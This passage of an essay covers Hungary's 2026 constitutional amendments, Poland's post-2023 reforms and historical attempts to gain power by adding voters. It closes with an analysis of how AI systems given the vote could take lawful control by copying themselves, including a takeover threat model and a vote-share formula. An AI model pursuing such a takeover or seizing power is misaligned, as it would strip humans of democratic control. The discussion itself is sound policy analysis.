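Magyar's politics probably mattered as much as his travels. In 2022 most former Jobbik voters preferred Fidesz to an alliance that included the left. Magyar came from the centre-right, and this time the left and liberal parties stood aside for him. Graham and Svolik's model predicts that voters will punish abuses more readily when the rival candidate is close to them on policy, and Magyar was much closer to Fidesz's voters than earlier challengers were. The election doesn't prove the model right, because he campaigned mainly on corruption and living standards, which can bring down a government in any democracy.

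### The amendments of June and July

Magyar's government took office in May. Like Orbán in 2010, he could now change the constitution without help from any other party.

The first change, in June, limited prime ministers to eight years in office. OSW's *Nowelizacja Konstytucji Węgier* (2026), an analysis from a Polish research centre, notes that the limit applies retroactively. It therefore bars Orbán, who had governed for 20 years in all. Magyar would reach the limit in 2034.

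The much broader 17th Amendment passed on 13 July by 139 votes to six. Fidesz boycotted the session, and the six votes against came from the far-right party Mi Hazánk. The amendment ended the term of the president, Tamás Sulyok, whom a Fidesz majority had elected in 2024. It set a retirement age of 70 for Constitutional Court judges and applied it to those already serving. They included the court's president, Péter Polt, who had been Prosecutor General during much of Orbán's rule. Scheppele says four judges lost their posts, while Fidesz says five.

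The amendment also limited members of parliament to 12 years in office and created an authority to recover public money that Orbán's associates had allegedly taken. According to Scheppele, it removed the two-thirds requirement from many ordinary areas of policy, so that a future government with a simple majority could change them.

Sulyok had tried to stop his removal by asking the Constitutional Court in June to interpret the constitution. Seven judges withdrew because the case affected them personally. The full court could not decide without them, and Polt took the case off the agenda (ma.hu's *HVG*, 2026). Magyar called the petition an attempted constitutional coup. Sulyok eventually signed the amendment, and his term ended on 20 July.

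On 11 August parliament elected András Baka, a former judge at the European Court of Human Rights, to replace him. Baka was the only candidate and received 140 votes, according to Xinhua's *Andras Baka elected as Hungary's new president* (2026). Six days later the Constitutional Court rejected all the petitions that Fidesz and its Christian Democratic ally had brought against the amendment, according to ta3's *Maďarský ústavný súd dal za pravdu vláde* (2026). The petitions were unlikely to succeed, because in 2013 Fidesz itself had barred the court from reviewing the content of constitutional amendments.

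### May a government break the rule of law to restore it?

Human Rights Watch accepts that the new government has a mandate to undo Fidesz's packing of state institutions, but in *Hungary* (2026) it objects to the haste and the lack of due process. The government gave the public five days to comment on the 17th Amendment. Parliament could already impeach the president under the constitution, but the government chose to end his term by amendment, without a hearing. Human Rights Watch also compares the judges' retirement age with the unlawful one that Fidesz introduced in 2011 to force out senior judges.

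Some Hungarian rights defenders similarly thought that Sulyok deserved to go but was still entitled to a fair procedure (Tóth-Szenesi and Windisch, 2026, *A Tisza egy huszárvágással intézi el Sulyokot*).

The government's supporters reply that Fidesz controlled the normal procedure. The Constitutional Court would have tried an impeachment, and Fidesz had chosen most of its judges. Sulyok could also have sent new laws to that court for review. ABC News' *Hungary passes constitutional amendment to remove Orbán-era president* (2026) reports that supporters feared he would use this power to obstruct the government's programme. They also had a precedent for the age limit, an earlier one that Fidesz lifted in 2013 to keep five of its preferred judges on the court.

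Tisza's 141 seats weaken the argument from obstruction, because the party could answer an adverse ruling by amending the constitution, as Fidesz had done for years. Sulyok's term was also due to end in March 2029, about a year before the next election. But three years of delay would have used up most of Magyar's first term. He also could not count on keeping his two-thirds majority, and without it, any remaining Fidesz appointees would have been very hard to remove.

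Scheppele concedes that the dismissals violate the rule of law, since a person elected for a fixed term should normally be able to finish it, but she defends them on political grounds. A new government has about four years to free institutions from the old regime's control and achieve enough to win re-election, and she thinks governments that move slowly do neither. She compares 2026 with 1989 and 1990, when new governments across the region dismissed communist officials with few individual hearings and, she says, without objections from human rights groups.

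The comparison has two problems. The communist officials came from one-party states, whereas Sulyok was elected by a parliament that voters had chosen, even if in an unfair election. Hungary's own transition from communism was also unusually legalistic. In 1992 its Constitutional Court struck down a law that would have reopened prosecutions for communist-era crimes, reasoning that a state cannot establish the rule of law by violating it. Scheppele would probably say that this caution suits a negotiated transition better than a recovery from Orbán's rule.

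Baka's career gives the critics one of their better arguments. He was president of the Supreme Court until Orbán's government cut his term short at the end of 2011, using constitutional provisions that he could not challenge in any court. In 2016 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Hungary had violated his right to a court and his freedom of expression. He then became president of Hungary because another government had ended Sulyok's term by constitutional amendment. The cases differ, since Baka was a judge who had criticised the government's judicial reforms and Sulyok held a political office, but Polt and the others who were retired were also judges.

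In *Magyar's Rule of Law Chainsaw Risks Cutting Down the Roots*, Jaraczewski (2026) takes a position between the two camps, calling the dismissals "perilous but necessary".

In a poll by the firm Publicus between 18 and 25 August, 27 percent of Hungarians said they would accept any lawful means of dismantling Fidesz's system (Népszava, *Publicus*, 2026). Another 36 percent thought it important that, if the government used methods they would otherwise object to, it did so only to clean up public life. This resembles Svolik's finding that voters are lenient towards their own side, and suggests that the public would be slow to stop Magyar if he went too far.

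### Has Magyar limited his own power?

The amendments were lawful changes to an existing constitution by Kelsen's test, because they had the required majority. The result is less certain under Schmitt's test, which requires that opponents keep an equal chance of winning.

The 12-year limit for members of parliament applies to everyone, but it will hurt Fidesz far more at the next election, because its leading politicians have sat for decades and most of Tisza's are new. Gergely Gulyás resigned as leader of Fidesz's parliamentary group because the limit would keep him out of the next parliament. In a legal analysis submitted to the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, Fidesz argued that the limit also restricts voters' freedom to choose (summarised in Ancsy (2026), *A Fidesz-frakció a Velencei Bizottság delegációjával találkozott Budapesten*). The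 complaint is fair, because a limit that counted only future service would have protected against entrenchment without removing so many of the government's current opponents.

Other measures would reduce the government's power. Tüske (2026), in *A Tisza hozzányúl a választási rendszerhez, korlátozná a hatalmat*, reported in July that Tisza plans a more proportional election law that would make two-thirds majorities less likely. If the 2026 vote were repeated under a fully proportional law, Tisza would win about 34 fewer seats and could no longer amend the constitution alone.

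On 4 December 2026 Magyar opened the process of writing a new constitution. Molnár (2026), in *Már lehet véleményezni az alkotmányozási folyamatról szóló jogszabályt*, describes a draft law for a 40-member body to help the government prepare it. The governing party would nominate ten members, the opposition groups in parliament six, parties outside parliament four, and civil society groups seven. Legal scholars' institutions would choose ten, and the bar, the judges' council and the prosecutor general would choose one each. Citizens can comment on the draft law until 15 January. Magyar expects the work to take about a year and has promised a referendum. He also says the next election will take place under new rules.

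This is much more open than Fidesz's procedure in 2011. But the new body would only assist the government, and Tisza has enough seats to adopt a constitution by itself.

The referendum could constrain the government. In *Ráéghet az alkotmányozás ígérete Magyar Péterékre*, written for a pro-Fidesz daily, Máté (2026) points out that Tisza's voters alone could not make the result valid, because the present rules require more than half of the electorate to cast valid votes. Tisza's 54 percent on a turnout of 79 percent came to only about 43 percent of eligible voters. A boycott by everyone else could therefore defeat the constitution unless the government first changed the rule, which Máté suspects it might.

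In the summer, Sulyok asked the Venice Commission for an opinion on his removal. The Commission postponed it, and the government added its own questions about the new constitution. Sereg (2026), in *Egyre több a kérdőjel Sulyok Tamás ügyében, a kormány lépése is bekavart*, reports that the opinion is now due at the Commission's session of 11 and 12 December.

### Poland after 2023

Scheppele argues that a government can restore democratic institutions only if it wins by a very large margin. She contrasts Hungary with Poland, Brazil and the United States, where the opposition won only narrowly. In Poland, Donald Tusk's coalition took office in December 2023 with 248 of the 460 seats in the Sejm, 59 short of what it needed to amend the constitution. President Duda, an ally of PiS, could veto its laws, and overriding a veto took three-fifths of the votes, or 276 with every member present. Duda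 could also send bills to the Constitutional Tribunal, which PiS appointees still controlled.

The government therefore began with steps that did not require new laws. Within about a week it dismissed the heads of public television and radio, using the state's rights as the owner of the companies, although PiS had given the power to dismiss them to a separate media council. When Duda vetoed money for the broadcasters, the government put them into liquidation. In January 2024 the justice minister, Adam Bodnar, removed the national prosecutor, arguing that his appointment two years earlier had been invalid. The government also stopped publishing the Tribunal's rulings, as the PiS government had refused to publish some in 2016.

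It had legal arguments for each of these steps, but lawyers who had opposed PiS disagreed about whether those arguments were good enough. Magyar's amendments were harsher, but their formal validity was much easier to defend. A government with a weak majority may have to rely on disputed readings of the law, and its opponents can then say that both sides break the rules.

Tusk's coalition passed laws to reform the Tribunal and the council that selects judges. Duda sent them to the Tribunal in 2024 instead of signing them. The government had hoped for a friendlier president after the 2025 election, but Karol Nawrocki, whom PiS supported, won with 50.9 percent of the vote.

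Poland supports Scheppele's view, but Brazil complicates it. Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva beat President Jair Bolsonaro in 2022 with 50.9 percent of the vote and never came close to controlling a constitutional majority. Even so, V-Dem classes Brazil as one of the few countries now becoming more democratic, a result that I-CONnect's *Brazil in the V-Dem Democracy Report 2026* finds surprising. Bolsonaro had not captured the country's highest courts, and in 2023 the electoral court barred him from office until 2030. The size of the majority a new government needs probably depends on how much its predecessor captured and how firmly it entrenched those changes. Hungary needed a very large majority because Fidesz had made so many changes that only a two-thirds vote could reverse.

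A majority of that size is dangerous in itself, as Hungary found after 2010. Scheppele admits that part of her is terrified by how quickly Magyar is changing the constitution. She said in July that his choice of president would be an early sign of his intentions. His choice, Baka, is more independent than a party loyalist would have been. Changing the election law will be a harder test, because Tisza would lose seats.

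### Why Fidesz could lose

The political scientist Carolina Plescia names election integrity, non-violent protest and early action as the main conditions for reversing a democratic decline, according to Rudolphina's *Democracy Report 2026*. In Hungary, action came only after Fidesz had governed for 16 years. Earlier action would surely have made the repairs easier, but the reversal did not depend on it.

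Fidesz's defeat depended on an honest count. Judging by the opposition's tally sheets, Maduro's government lost the July 2024 vote in Venezuela by an even wider margin than Fidesz did, but it stayed in power. Fidesz had tilted almost everything before the count in its own favor, but it left office when it lost. Magyar had also been free to found a party, travel and stand for election, whereas founding a party was a crime in Germany after July 1933.

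Even with an honest count, Fidesz would have kept its constitutional majority indefinitely under the same rules if its supporters had stayed loyal. Its share of the vote fell from 54 percent in 2022 to 38 percent in 2026, and in both elections the system turned the winner's lead of about 16 points into two-thirds of the seats. Some of the change came from people who had not voted in 2022, but much of it must have come from former Fidesz voters who had changed their minds.

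## Has anyone taken power by adding new voters?

A losing party can win without changing anyone's mind if enough new supporters join the electorate. They may move into a district, gain citizenship, or belong to a group that has just gained the right to vote. A religious commune took over an Oregon town this way in 1982 but failed to take over the surrounding county. The governments of Hungary and Venezuela added voters to strengthen the power they already had.

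Hitler, Chávez and Orbán first won over people who could already vote, and such supporters can change their minds. Adding enough new voters can defeat an existing majority even if none of its members switch sides. Suppose that 1,000 people vote and a movement has 400 of them. It can win by persuading 101 opponents or by adding 201 loyal newcomers. If only three-quarters of the newcomers support it, it needs just over 400 of them, and if they split evenly, no number is enough. In general, if a movement has a share *s* of *N* existing votes and the support of a share *b* of newcomers, with *b* above one half, it needs more than *N*(1 − 2*s*)/(2*b* − 1) newcomers to win.

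Voters who oppose adding new voters may be defending a fair rule or their own privilege. A majority vote cannot settle which, because somebody must first decide who may vote in it. The same problem would arise again if digital minds (AI systems or brain emulations with interests of their own) gained the vote.

### Antelope and Wasco County

In June 1981 followers of Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh, an Indian spiritual teacher, moved to a 64,000-acre ranch in Oregon and began building a town called Rajneeshpuram. The county had zoned the ranch as farmland, so they also bought property in Antelope, a nearby town of about 40 people. In 1982 residents tried to abolish the town's government before the newcomers could control it, but enough Rajneeshees had already registered to vote there to defeat the proposal. The Rajneeshees won the council later that year. *The 1984 Rajneeshee Bioterrorism Attack* (Turner,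 Marinconz and Shimp, 2025) reports that they then raised taxes to force out older residents on fixed incomes, and that an armed "Peace Force" patrolled the streets.

A few dozen people had been enough to win Antelope, but Wasco County had about 14,000 other voters. The commune aimed to win two of the three seats on the county court, the county's governing body, in November 1984. It first encouraged more than 1,500 followers and sympathisers to move in. In September it launched Share-A-Home, a programme that bused in about 3,500 homeless people from cities across the United States and gave them free food and lodging. The New Republic's *Bhagwan's Biggest Gamble* describes loudspeaker announcements at dinner telling adult citizens that they could register to vote. Some of the homeless people said the commune withheld food, clothing or bedding from those who refused to register.

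The commune delivered more than 3,000 registration cards to the county. On 10 October the county clerk, Sue Proffitt, halted registration because of "the probability of voter fraud", and Oregon's secretary of state, Norma Paulus, required new applicants to attend individual hearings. The Oregon Daily Emerald (1984) reported that applicants had to be US citizens, at least 18 years old, and resident in Oregon for 20 days before the election. The most disputed question was whether they intended to stay in the county afterwards.

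At the first hearing, on 23 October, officials accepted only 14 of about 200 applicants. Nobody from the commune came to the second hearing. The commune's only declared candidate withdrew, and on election day just 249 residents of Rajneeshpuram voted, with hardly any of them voting in the county contest.

Much of what the commune did was lawful. People may buy property in a town, move there and vote, even if they came to win an election. The US Supreme Court held in 1965 that a state may not deny residents the vote because of how they might use it, and in 1972 it struck down a one-year residence requirement for voting. Busing homeless people to the ranch was also lawful, but they could vote in the county only if they meant to live there. The commune weakened the claim that they did by promising free tickets home to anyone who did not settle in. Withholding food to make people register, if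 it happened, was illegal.

The hearings are harder to judge. They covered all new applicants in the county, and only 19 of the first 174 notices went to Rajneeshpuram. Opponents from elsewhere in Oregon had also talked of coming to vote in Wasco County, so officials had reason to check newcomers on both sides. But applicants had to prove their intentions a few weeks before an election, and an honest newcomer could easily have failed.

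Ma Anand Sheela, Rajneesh's secretary, also planned to reduce the number of opposing voters by making them ill. In August her associates gave contaminated water to visiting members of the county court, one of whom nearly died. In September they put salmonella in salad bars and other food at ten restaurants in The Dalles, the county seat, and 751 people fell ill. The September attack came too early to affect the November vote, and the group did not repeat it then. Health investigators at first blamed poor food handling. Sheela pleaded guilty in 1986 and served about three years in prison.

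Turner and colleagues estimate that the commune would have had only about 5,500 votes even if every registration had succeeded. To beat a single opponent, it would have needed more than 8,500 of the other 14,000 voters to stay at home, over eleven times the number of people it poisoned. It could also have won if those voters had split evenly among three candidates, but they had strong reasons to unite.

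### The Transvaal and its foreign miners

Oregon's officials strictly applied an existing residence rule, whereas the government of the Transvaal, a Boer republic in southern Africa, changed its rule. After prospectors found gold on the Witwatersrand in 1886, tens of thousands of foreigners, mostly British, came to work there. The Boers called them Uitlanders, or outlanders. Contemporaries thought the Uitlanders soon outnumbered the Boers, although estimates varied widely. Only white men could vote, so both sides left the Black majority out of the argument over voting rights.

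Before 1890, a foreigner could obtain full voting rights after five years. That year President Paul Kruger's government raised this to 14 years for elections to the presidency and the main chamber of parliament. It also created a second chamber, which naturalised foreigners could vote for after two years, but the main chamber could overrule it. The Uitlanders, who paid much of the state's revenue, therefore gained little political power.

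Kruger had good reason to fear for the republic's independence. At the end of 1895, Leander Starr Jameson, a British colonial administrator, led about 500 police into the Transvaal to start an Uitlander uprising. None happened, and Boer forces captured the raiders within days. The raid showed that some British politicians in the region wanted to overthrow the republic, but also that the Uitlanders were much less united than either side had thought.

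Britain took up the Uitlanders' demand for the vote. At a conference in Bloemfontein in June 1899, Alfred Milner, the British high commissioner, asked that they get the vote after five years' residence, including time already spent there. Kruger offered seven years and accused Milner of really wanting the country. That August the Transvaal offered five years, on condition that Britain stop interfering in its affairs. Britain refused these terms, and war began in October. Historians disagree about how much the British government cared about miners' votes, as opposed to its own supremacy in a region with the world's richest goldfield.

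Britain won the war in 1902 and annexed the Transvaal. When it restored self-government, white men from both groups voted in the election of February 1907. Het Volk, a party led by the former Boer general Louis Botha, won 37 of the 69 seats and formed the government. British voters had divided among several parties, partly because many white workers disliked the mine owners. The war and the departure of many miners make this an imperfect test of what would have happened in the 1890s, but it was the only election in which the Uitlanders could have outvoted the Boers by voting as a bloc.

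### Hungarian voters abroad

A sitting government can add voters more easily than a commune can, because it writes the rules on citizenship and registration. In 2010 Orbán's new government offered citizenship to ethnic Hungarians in neighbouring countries, and its election law later let them vote by post for a party list, but not for a district candidate. By the 2014 election, about 600,000 people had accepted citizenship and 193,793 non-residents had registered to vote, according to Pogonyi's *Non-resident votes may tip the balance in Hungarian Parliamentary elections*.

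| Election | Postal votes | For Fidesz (percent) | Estimated seats gained | Fidesz's seats (133 needed for two-thirds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 128,000 | 95 | 1 | 133 |
| 2018 | 225,000 | 96 | about 2 | 133 |
| 2022 | 262,000 | 94 | 2 | 135 |
| 2026 | 336,000 | 84 | 1 | 52 |

The seat estimates for 2014 and 2022 come from the research institute Political Capital, as reported by the Polish research centre IES (2026). The 2018 estimate is a rough calculation from the turnout figures in *The 2018 Hungarian National Elections* (Tóka 2019) and the number of votes needed to win a list seat in 2014, slightly more than 80,000.

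The new voters never decided who governed, but they almost certainly supplied the seat that gave Fidesz its two-thirds majority in 2014, and probably did so again in 2018. In 2022 Fidesz would have kept its two-thirds majority without them, with exactly the 133 seats required. According to 4liberty.eu, Fidesz received 122,588 votes from abroad in 2014, while its winners' surplus votes added 766,708 to its list total, about six times as many.

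Letting these people vote is defensible, since many democracies allow citizens abroad to do so. But Hungary treated two groups of citizens abroad differently. Emigrants who still had a Hungarian address, many of whom worked in western Europe, could not vote by post and had to travel to a consulate. Tóka estimates that only about 5 percent did.

The postal system was also easy to abuse. Political Capital (2026) and other Hungarian monitoring groups found that organisations close to Fidesz collected ballots door to door in Romania and Serbia, and that officials did not remove dead people from the register, which listed 496,286 postal voters in 2026. ODIHR's *Statement of Preliminary Findings and Conclusions* (2026) also raises serious concerns about the register's reliability. None of this proves that fraud produced Fidesz's share, which was high enough to suggest real loyalty as well.

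That loyalty weakened in 2026. Kállai, Majtényi and Nagy, in *Hungary’s electoral system and the 2026 minority vote*, put Tisza's share of the postal vote at 13.8 percent, the best result any rival of Fidesz had achieved. Taking the vote away is much harder than granting it. Before the election Klára Dobrev, leader of the opposition party DK, called the non-resident vote unfair to Hungarian taxpayers and proposed restricting it, but IES reports that no other party supported the proposal. Tisza promised only to give all citizens abroad the same way of voting.

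### Venezuela's identity cards

The Venezuelan government added voters much faster. In 2003 and 2004, as Chávez's opponents collected signatures for a recall referendum, it sent teams into poor neighbourhoods to issue identity cards, in a campaign called Mission Identity. The Miami Herald's *Chávez effort boosts voter rolls* (2004) reports that the electoral register grew 12 percent, from 12.5 million people in April to about 14 million in July, a few weeks before the vote. According to an electoral council document that a Caracas newspaper obtained, about 1.8 million Venezuelans received their first card and 500,000 undocumented immigrants became citizens through an "express" procedure.

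The campaign had a legitimate purpose, since many poor Venezuelans had never had documents and registering to vote had been slow and frustrating. But the campaign reached the areas where Chávez had most support, when he most needed votes. *Clientelism and Social Funds* (2007) finds a similar mixture of motives in his other social programmes, which helped the very poor and also served the government's electoral interests.

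Not all new citizens supported the government that had given them citizenship. The Miami Herald interviewed a Peruvian shoe seller who planned to vote for Chávez because the police could no longer harass him. A Peruvian maid intended to vote against Chávez, although she said officials had told her that the opposition would cancel her card if it won.

Chávez won the referendum of August 2004 by about 1.8 million votes. Even if all 1.5 million voters added since April had voted for him, he would have won without them by about 300,000. If, more realistically, 70 percent of them voted, in line with general turnout, and three-quarters of those supported him, they would have added about 525,000 votes to his lead, less than a third of the total margin.

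Jiménez and Hidalgo (2014), in *Forensic Analysis of Venezuelan Elections during the Chávez Presidency*, argue that changes to the register mattered more. They searched the results for statistical anomalies and found irregular changes to the register that they consider decisive for Chávez's majority in 2004, although they say their results do not prove fraud. On the official totals, the registrations since April could not have decided the result alone, so earlier additions or other irregularities would have to explain part of the effect. The Carter Center, an American organisation that observed the referendum, recommended an outside audit of the register that would also examine claims that voters had "migrated" within it.

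New supporters helped Chávez only because the electoral authorities treated the recall as a plebiscite. Under a literal reading of the constitution, extra votes to keep him would have made no difference.

### South Carolina's Black majority

New voters took control of the state government in South Carolina, but they were residents whom the state had barred from voting, not people whom a party had brought in. About 59 percent of the population was Black in 1870, and most had been enslaved until 1865. In 1867 Congress put most of the defeated Confederate states under military rule and required them to let Black men vote. The US Army ran voter registration in South Carolina, and the state's white politicians could not block it. About 80,000 Black men and 47,000 white men registered.

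Black delegates formed a majority of the convention that wrote a new constitution in 1868, and Black members then held a majority in the lower house of the legislature. The new voters overwhelmingly supported the Republicans, the party that had ended slavery. White opponents called the result "Negro rule", although every governor in the period was white. They also complained of corruption, which was real. But the Republicans opened public schools to all children and kept holding elections that their opponents could contest, so this was not a legal revolution by Schmitt's test of the equal chance. The new voters were not completely united, either. In 1874 a dissident Republican ran for governor with the support of many white Democrats and took a large minority of the vote.

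The Democrats themselves denied Republicans an equal chance in the 1876 election. During the campaign, armed white groups known as Red Shirts broke up Republican meetings, and white men killed at least six Black men at Hamburg in July. Edgefield County reported more votes than it had eligible voters. Both parties claimed the governorship, and the Republican government collapsed in April 1877, when President Rutherford Hayes withdrew the federal troops protecting it.

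White Democrats then used the law to make their victory permanent. An 1882 statute made voters register again and required a separate ballot box for each office. Officials rejected ballots in the wrong box, so a voter who could not read the labels might lose his vote. Benjamin Tillman, who had taken part in the Hamburg killings, later became governor and a US senator. In 1895 he led a convention to write another constitution. Only six of its 160 members were Black, although the state's population was still about 60 percent Black.

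The federal constitution prohibited denying the vote because of race, so the new state constitution's voting rules did not mention race. They required two years' residence in the state and one in the county, payment of a poll tax six months before an election, and a literacy or property test. Until 1898 a man who could not read could qualify by explaining a passage to a registrar's satisfaction, which allowed officials to accept illiterate white men and reject Black ones. The convention put the constitution into force without a popular vote. Tillman later told the US Senate that the convention's purpose was to disfranchise Black voters, "as many of them as we could".

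The Republican vote for president in South Carolina fell from about 92,000 in 1876 to about 3,500 in 1900. In 1898 the US Supreme Court upheld similar rules in Mississippi because they did not mention race. Most Black South Carolinians could not vote again until the 1960s.

### Women and the missing bloc

Politicians in many countries also expected women to vote as a bloc, and some refused them the vote for that reason. The French Senate repeatedly rejected women's suffrage between the world wars, partly because anticlerical senators thought women would vote as their priests told them. French women first voted in 1945.

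Spain's parliament had the same argument in 1931. Victoria Kent, a left-wing deputy, wanted to postpone women's suffrage to protect the new republic from the Catholic right. Clara Campoamor, a liberal, replied that a republic could not exclude half its people, and parliament approved women's suffrage by 161 votes to 121. When the right won the 1933 election, many on the left blamed women. But women could also vote in February 1936, when a reunited left won, so the left's divisions explain its 1933 defeat better than bloc voting by women does.

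In the United States, a constitutional amendment gave women the vote nationwide in August 1920 and nearly doubled the potential electorate. The political scientists Kevin Corder and Christina Wolbrecht estimate that about 36 percent of eligible women voted that November in the states they studied, compared with 68 percent of men. Women mostly supported the same parties as the men around them. Congress funded health care for mothers and infants in 1921 because it feared women would vote as a bloc, but let the programme expire in 1929 after they had not done so.

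Women sometimes voted differently from men. In the Weimar years, some German districts counted women's votes separately, and in those districts women favoured the Catholic Centre Party and the conservatives more than men did. So the Social Democrats gained less from women's suffrage than their rivals, although they had long campaigned for it and led the government that introduced it in 1918.

### Registration, speed and loyalty

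| Case | Who controlled registration | How fast the electorate grew | Did the newcomers vote as a bloc? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antelope, 1982 | county officials, who accepted them | months | yes |
| Wasco County, 1984 | county and state officials, who stopped them | weeks | they hardly voted |
| Transvaal, 1890–99 | the government they threatened | blocked | not in 1907 |
| Hungary, 2014–26 | the government they supported | years | yes, but less in 2026 |
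| Venezuela, 2004 | authorities friendly to the government | months | unclear |
| South Carolina, 1867–68 | the US Army | months | mostly |
| Women in the United States, 1920 | state and local officials | at once | no |

Control of registration best explains whether these groups gained power. Officials who answered to hostile voters stopped the newcomers in Wasco County and kept the Uitlanders waiting years for the vote. Black South Carolinians gained power while an outside authority protected their registration, and lost it after that authority withdrew.

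The speed at which voters were added mattered less by itself. American women joined the electorate very quickly without putting any one party in power, while Hungary added voters slowly and they helped produce a majority large enough to change the constitution. A sudden influx also alerts opponents. In Oregon, the commune had been busing people in for about five weeks when Proffitt halted registration.

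New voters' loyalty to a party seems to depend partly on whether they think their vote is in danger. Black voters in South Carolina could not safely support a party that wanted to disfranchise them. Hungarians abroad got the vote from Fidesz and heard another party propose to restrict it. After 1920 no major American party tried to take the vote from women as a group, so women could divide between the parties without risking their right to vote.

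## How could AI systems with the vote gain lawful control of a government?

No country lets AI systems vote. Election laws reserve the vote for human citizens, and AI systems are legally property. Before AI voters could take power lawfully, developers would have to build systems that many people regarded as possible citizens, and a state would have to give those systems the vote. AI voters could then multiply by copying, an advantage that the Rajneeshees and the Uitlanders lacked.

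### Law, opinion and forecasts

Legal personhood lets its holder own property, make contracts and sue, but does not by itself give the holder a vote. Companies are legal persons almost everywhere, and very few places let them vote. Newark, Delaware, let them vote in a 2018 referendum on borrowing, and one property manager cast 31 votes on behalf of 31 companies. The city later changed its rules.

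Some US states have ruled out even legal personhood for AI. Idaho did so in 2022 and Utah in 2024, in statutes that also deny personhood to animals and natural features. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would declare AI systems nonsentient and bar them from marrying, owning property or running companies. Such laws are ordinary statutes, so a later legislative majority could repeal them.

Public support for AI rights depends heavily on the right. In a 2023 survey by the Sentience Institute, an American research group, 38 percent of US adults supported legal rights for sentient AI, but 69 percent supported a ban on developing such AI. In 2020, Gabriel Lima and colleagues asked 1,270 people online about eleven possible rights for AI systems and robots. Respondents tended to oppose most of them but favoured protection from cruelty.

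For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 experts in AI, philosophy, forecasting and related fields. They defined a digital mind narrowly, as a computer system capable of subjective experience, with at least roughly a human's capacity for welfare. The median expert gave a 20 percent chance that somebody would create one by 2030, and 50 percent by 2050.

The experts then imagined that the first such mind was a machine-learning system created by 2040, and predicted what the world would be like ten years later. The median expert saw a 70 percent chance that at least 10,000 digital minds would persistently demand civil rights, such as self-ownership, legal personhood or the vote. Some pointed out that developers would have good commercial reasons to train their systems not to ask. The median expert expected 30 percent of citizens to support civil rights for digital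 minds, and only a tenth of those who answered expected majority support. Self-ownership was the example in that question, so support for giving digital minds the vote might well be lower.

On the same assumptions, the median expert thought that digital minds would match the combined welfare capacity of a billion humans within five years of the first digital mind's creation. The number of digital minds could therefore become enormous while most people still opposed giving them civil rights. But a minority of experts expected much slower growth, over decades or centuries. Caviola and Saad acknowledge that their sample probably overrepresents people who take digital minds seriously. The experts answered in February and March 2025.

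### Copying and one person, one vote

Shulman and Bostrom (2020) argue in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that, because anyone with enough hardware can copy software quickly and exactly, a digital population could grow as much in a fraction of one lifetime as the human population does in centuries, until it ran short of hardware. If its members had the same political rights as humans, democratic principles would entitle them to control the government, including welfare payments and the system of property.

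AI voters could do serious harm without being hostile. Suppose a state pays each of its 100 citizens a basic income of 1,000 dollars a month, and 900 digital minds then join the electorate and vote to share the same budget equally. Everyone would then get 100 dollars a month. A human could not live on that, though a digital mind might live well, since computing is cheap compared with food and housing.

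The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel has raised the case of minds that divide tactically before an election. One AI citizen might become a thousand the week before a vote and merge back into one the week after. If the electoral register counted minds on polling day, that citizen would get a thousand votes.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) write that digital beings with moral standing should have political representation. But they warn that the most obvious rule, one vote for each running copy, would give most power to whichever beings copied themselves fastest. The rule would also encourage beings to copy themselves just to gain votes, since those that didn't would lose influence to those that did.

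People could take control of a government by creating AI voters that support them. Bostrom and Shulman (2023) argue in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* that once somebody can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, a society must either change one-person-one-vote or regulate the creation of such minds. The minds could be made to support a company, a rich individual or the party in power. The Newark property manager did much the same on a smaller scale, with 31 companies.

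AI systems could be formidable organisers as well as numerous, because they could hold to a cause more single-mindedly than any human movement has. Each human they won over would reduce the number of AI voters they needed.

MacAskill and Moorhouse see arguments on both sides about whether giving AI systems rights would make a takeover more likely. AI systems with more freedom would start from a stronger position, which would make a coordinated takeover easier. But systems that could pursue their goals openly would have less reason to deceive people or seize power. The second argument seems more convincing for a right to wages than for the vote. Wages give an AI system something to lose by rebelling. The vote may do that too, but AI systems that can copy themselves could also use it to take control without rebelling.

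### Would it be wrong to exclude them?

Bradley and Saad (2025) make the opposing moral case in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*. They imagine Emma, an AI with a mind similar to an ordinary adult human's. She has no say in the laws and economic arrangements she is subject to, and she cannot vote, own property or freely enter into contracts. The company behind her even stops her from developing or expressing political views, to avoid annoying its customers. Bradley and Saad argue that if Emma has the interests her psychology suggests, she has much the same interest in political participation as anyone else.

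The argument is hard to dismiss for a mind as humanlike as Emma's. Shulman and Bostrom also warn anyone defending a special privilege for humans to consider how people once used similar arguments to justify oppressing other humans. The delegates to South Carolina's 1895 convention also wanted to stop a large group from outvoting those in power.

But Emma's interest in having a say doesn't determine how much her vote should count after she copies herself. Shulman and Bostrom expect that if humans could make exact duplicates of themselves, constitutions would change so that elections did not depend on who could afford the most "voting-clones". One possible change would require the creator to share a single vote with the copies. Emma and 9,999 copies would then have one ten-thousandth of a vote each, so copying herself would not increase their combined voting power.

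This rule would protect humans but disadvantage the copies. Each copy would have to obey the same laws as a human with a full vote, and it might have had no choice about being created, especially if a company made it. The rule would also need to define a copy, because a developer could change each new mind slightly and claim that it was a different individual, as human siblings are.

The alternative is to limit how many minds anyone may create. For humans, such a limit would violate reproductive liberty, but Shulman and Bostrom reply that people would accept limits too if they could produce a baby every few minutes by feeding garden waste into a machine. This option avoids giving anyone a fraction of a vote, but enforcing it would be intrusive. Bostrom and Shulman think society would need to be able to govern what happens on any hardware that could house such minds, including privately owned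 computers. They also suggest limiting the political power of illegally made copies, to reduce the incentive to make them.

### How many votes would they need?

Suppose 100 humans vote and 20 of them support a party that every AI voter also supports. With 70 AI voters, the party gets 90 votes out of 170, or 53 percent, the same share Fidesz won in 2010.

In general, let *h* be the share of human voters who support the party, *t* the share of the total vote it needs, and *r* the number of AI voters for each human voter. Its share of the vote is (*r* + *h*)/(1 + *r*). Setting this to at least *t* and rearranging gives

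*r* ≥ (*t* − *h*)/(1 − *t*).

The next table applies the formula to several thresholds, with past cases for comparison.

| Share of vote needed (percent) | What it would win | AI voters per human voter, with no human support | With 20 percent of humans | With 40 percent of humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | 66 percent of seats, as in Turkey in 2002 | 0.52 | 0.21 | none |
| 45 | two-thirds of seats, as in Hungary in 2014 | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
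| 50 | a referendum (with one vote more) | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
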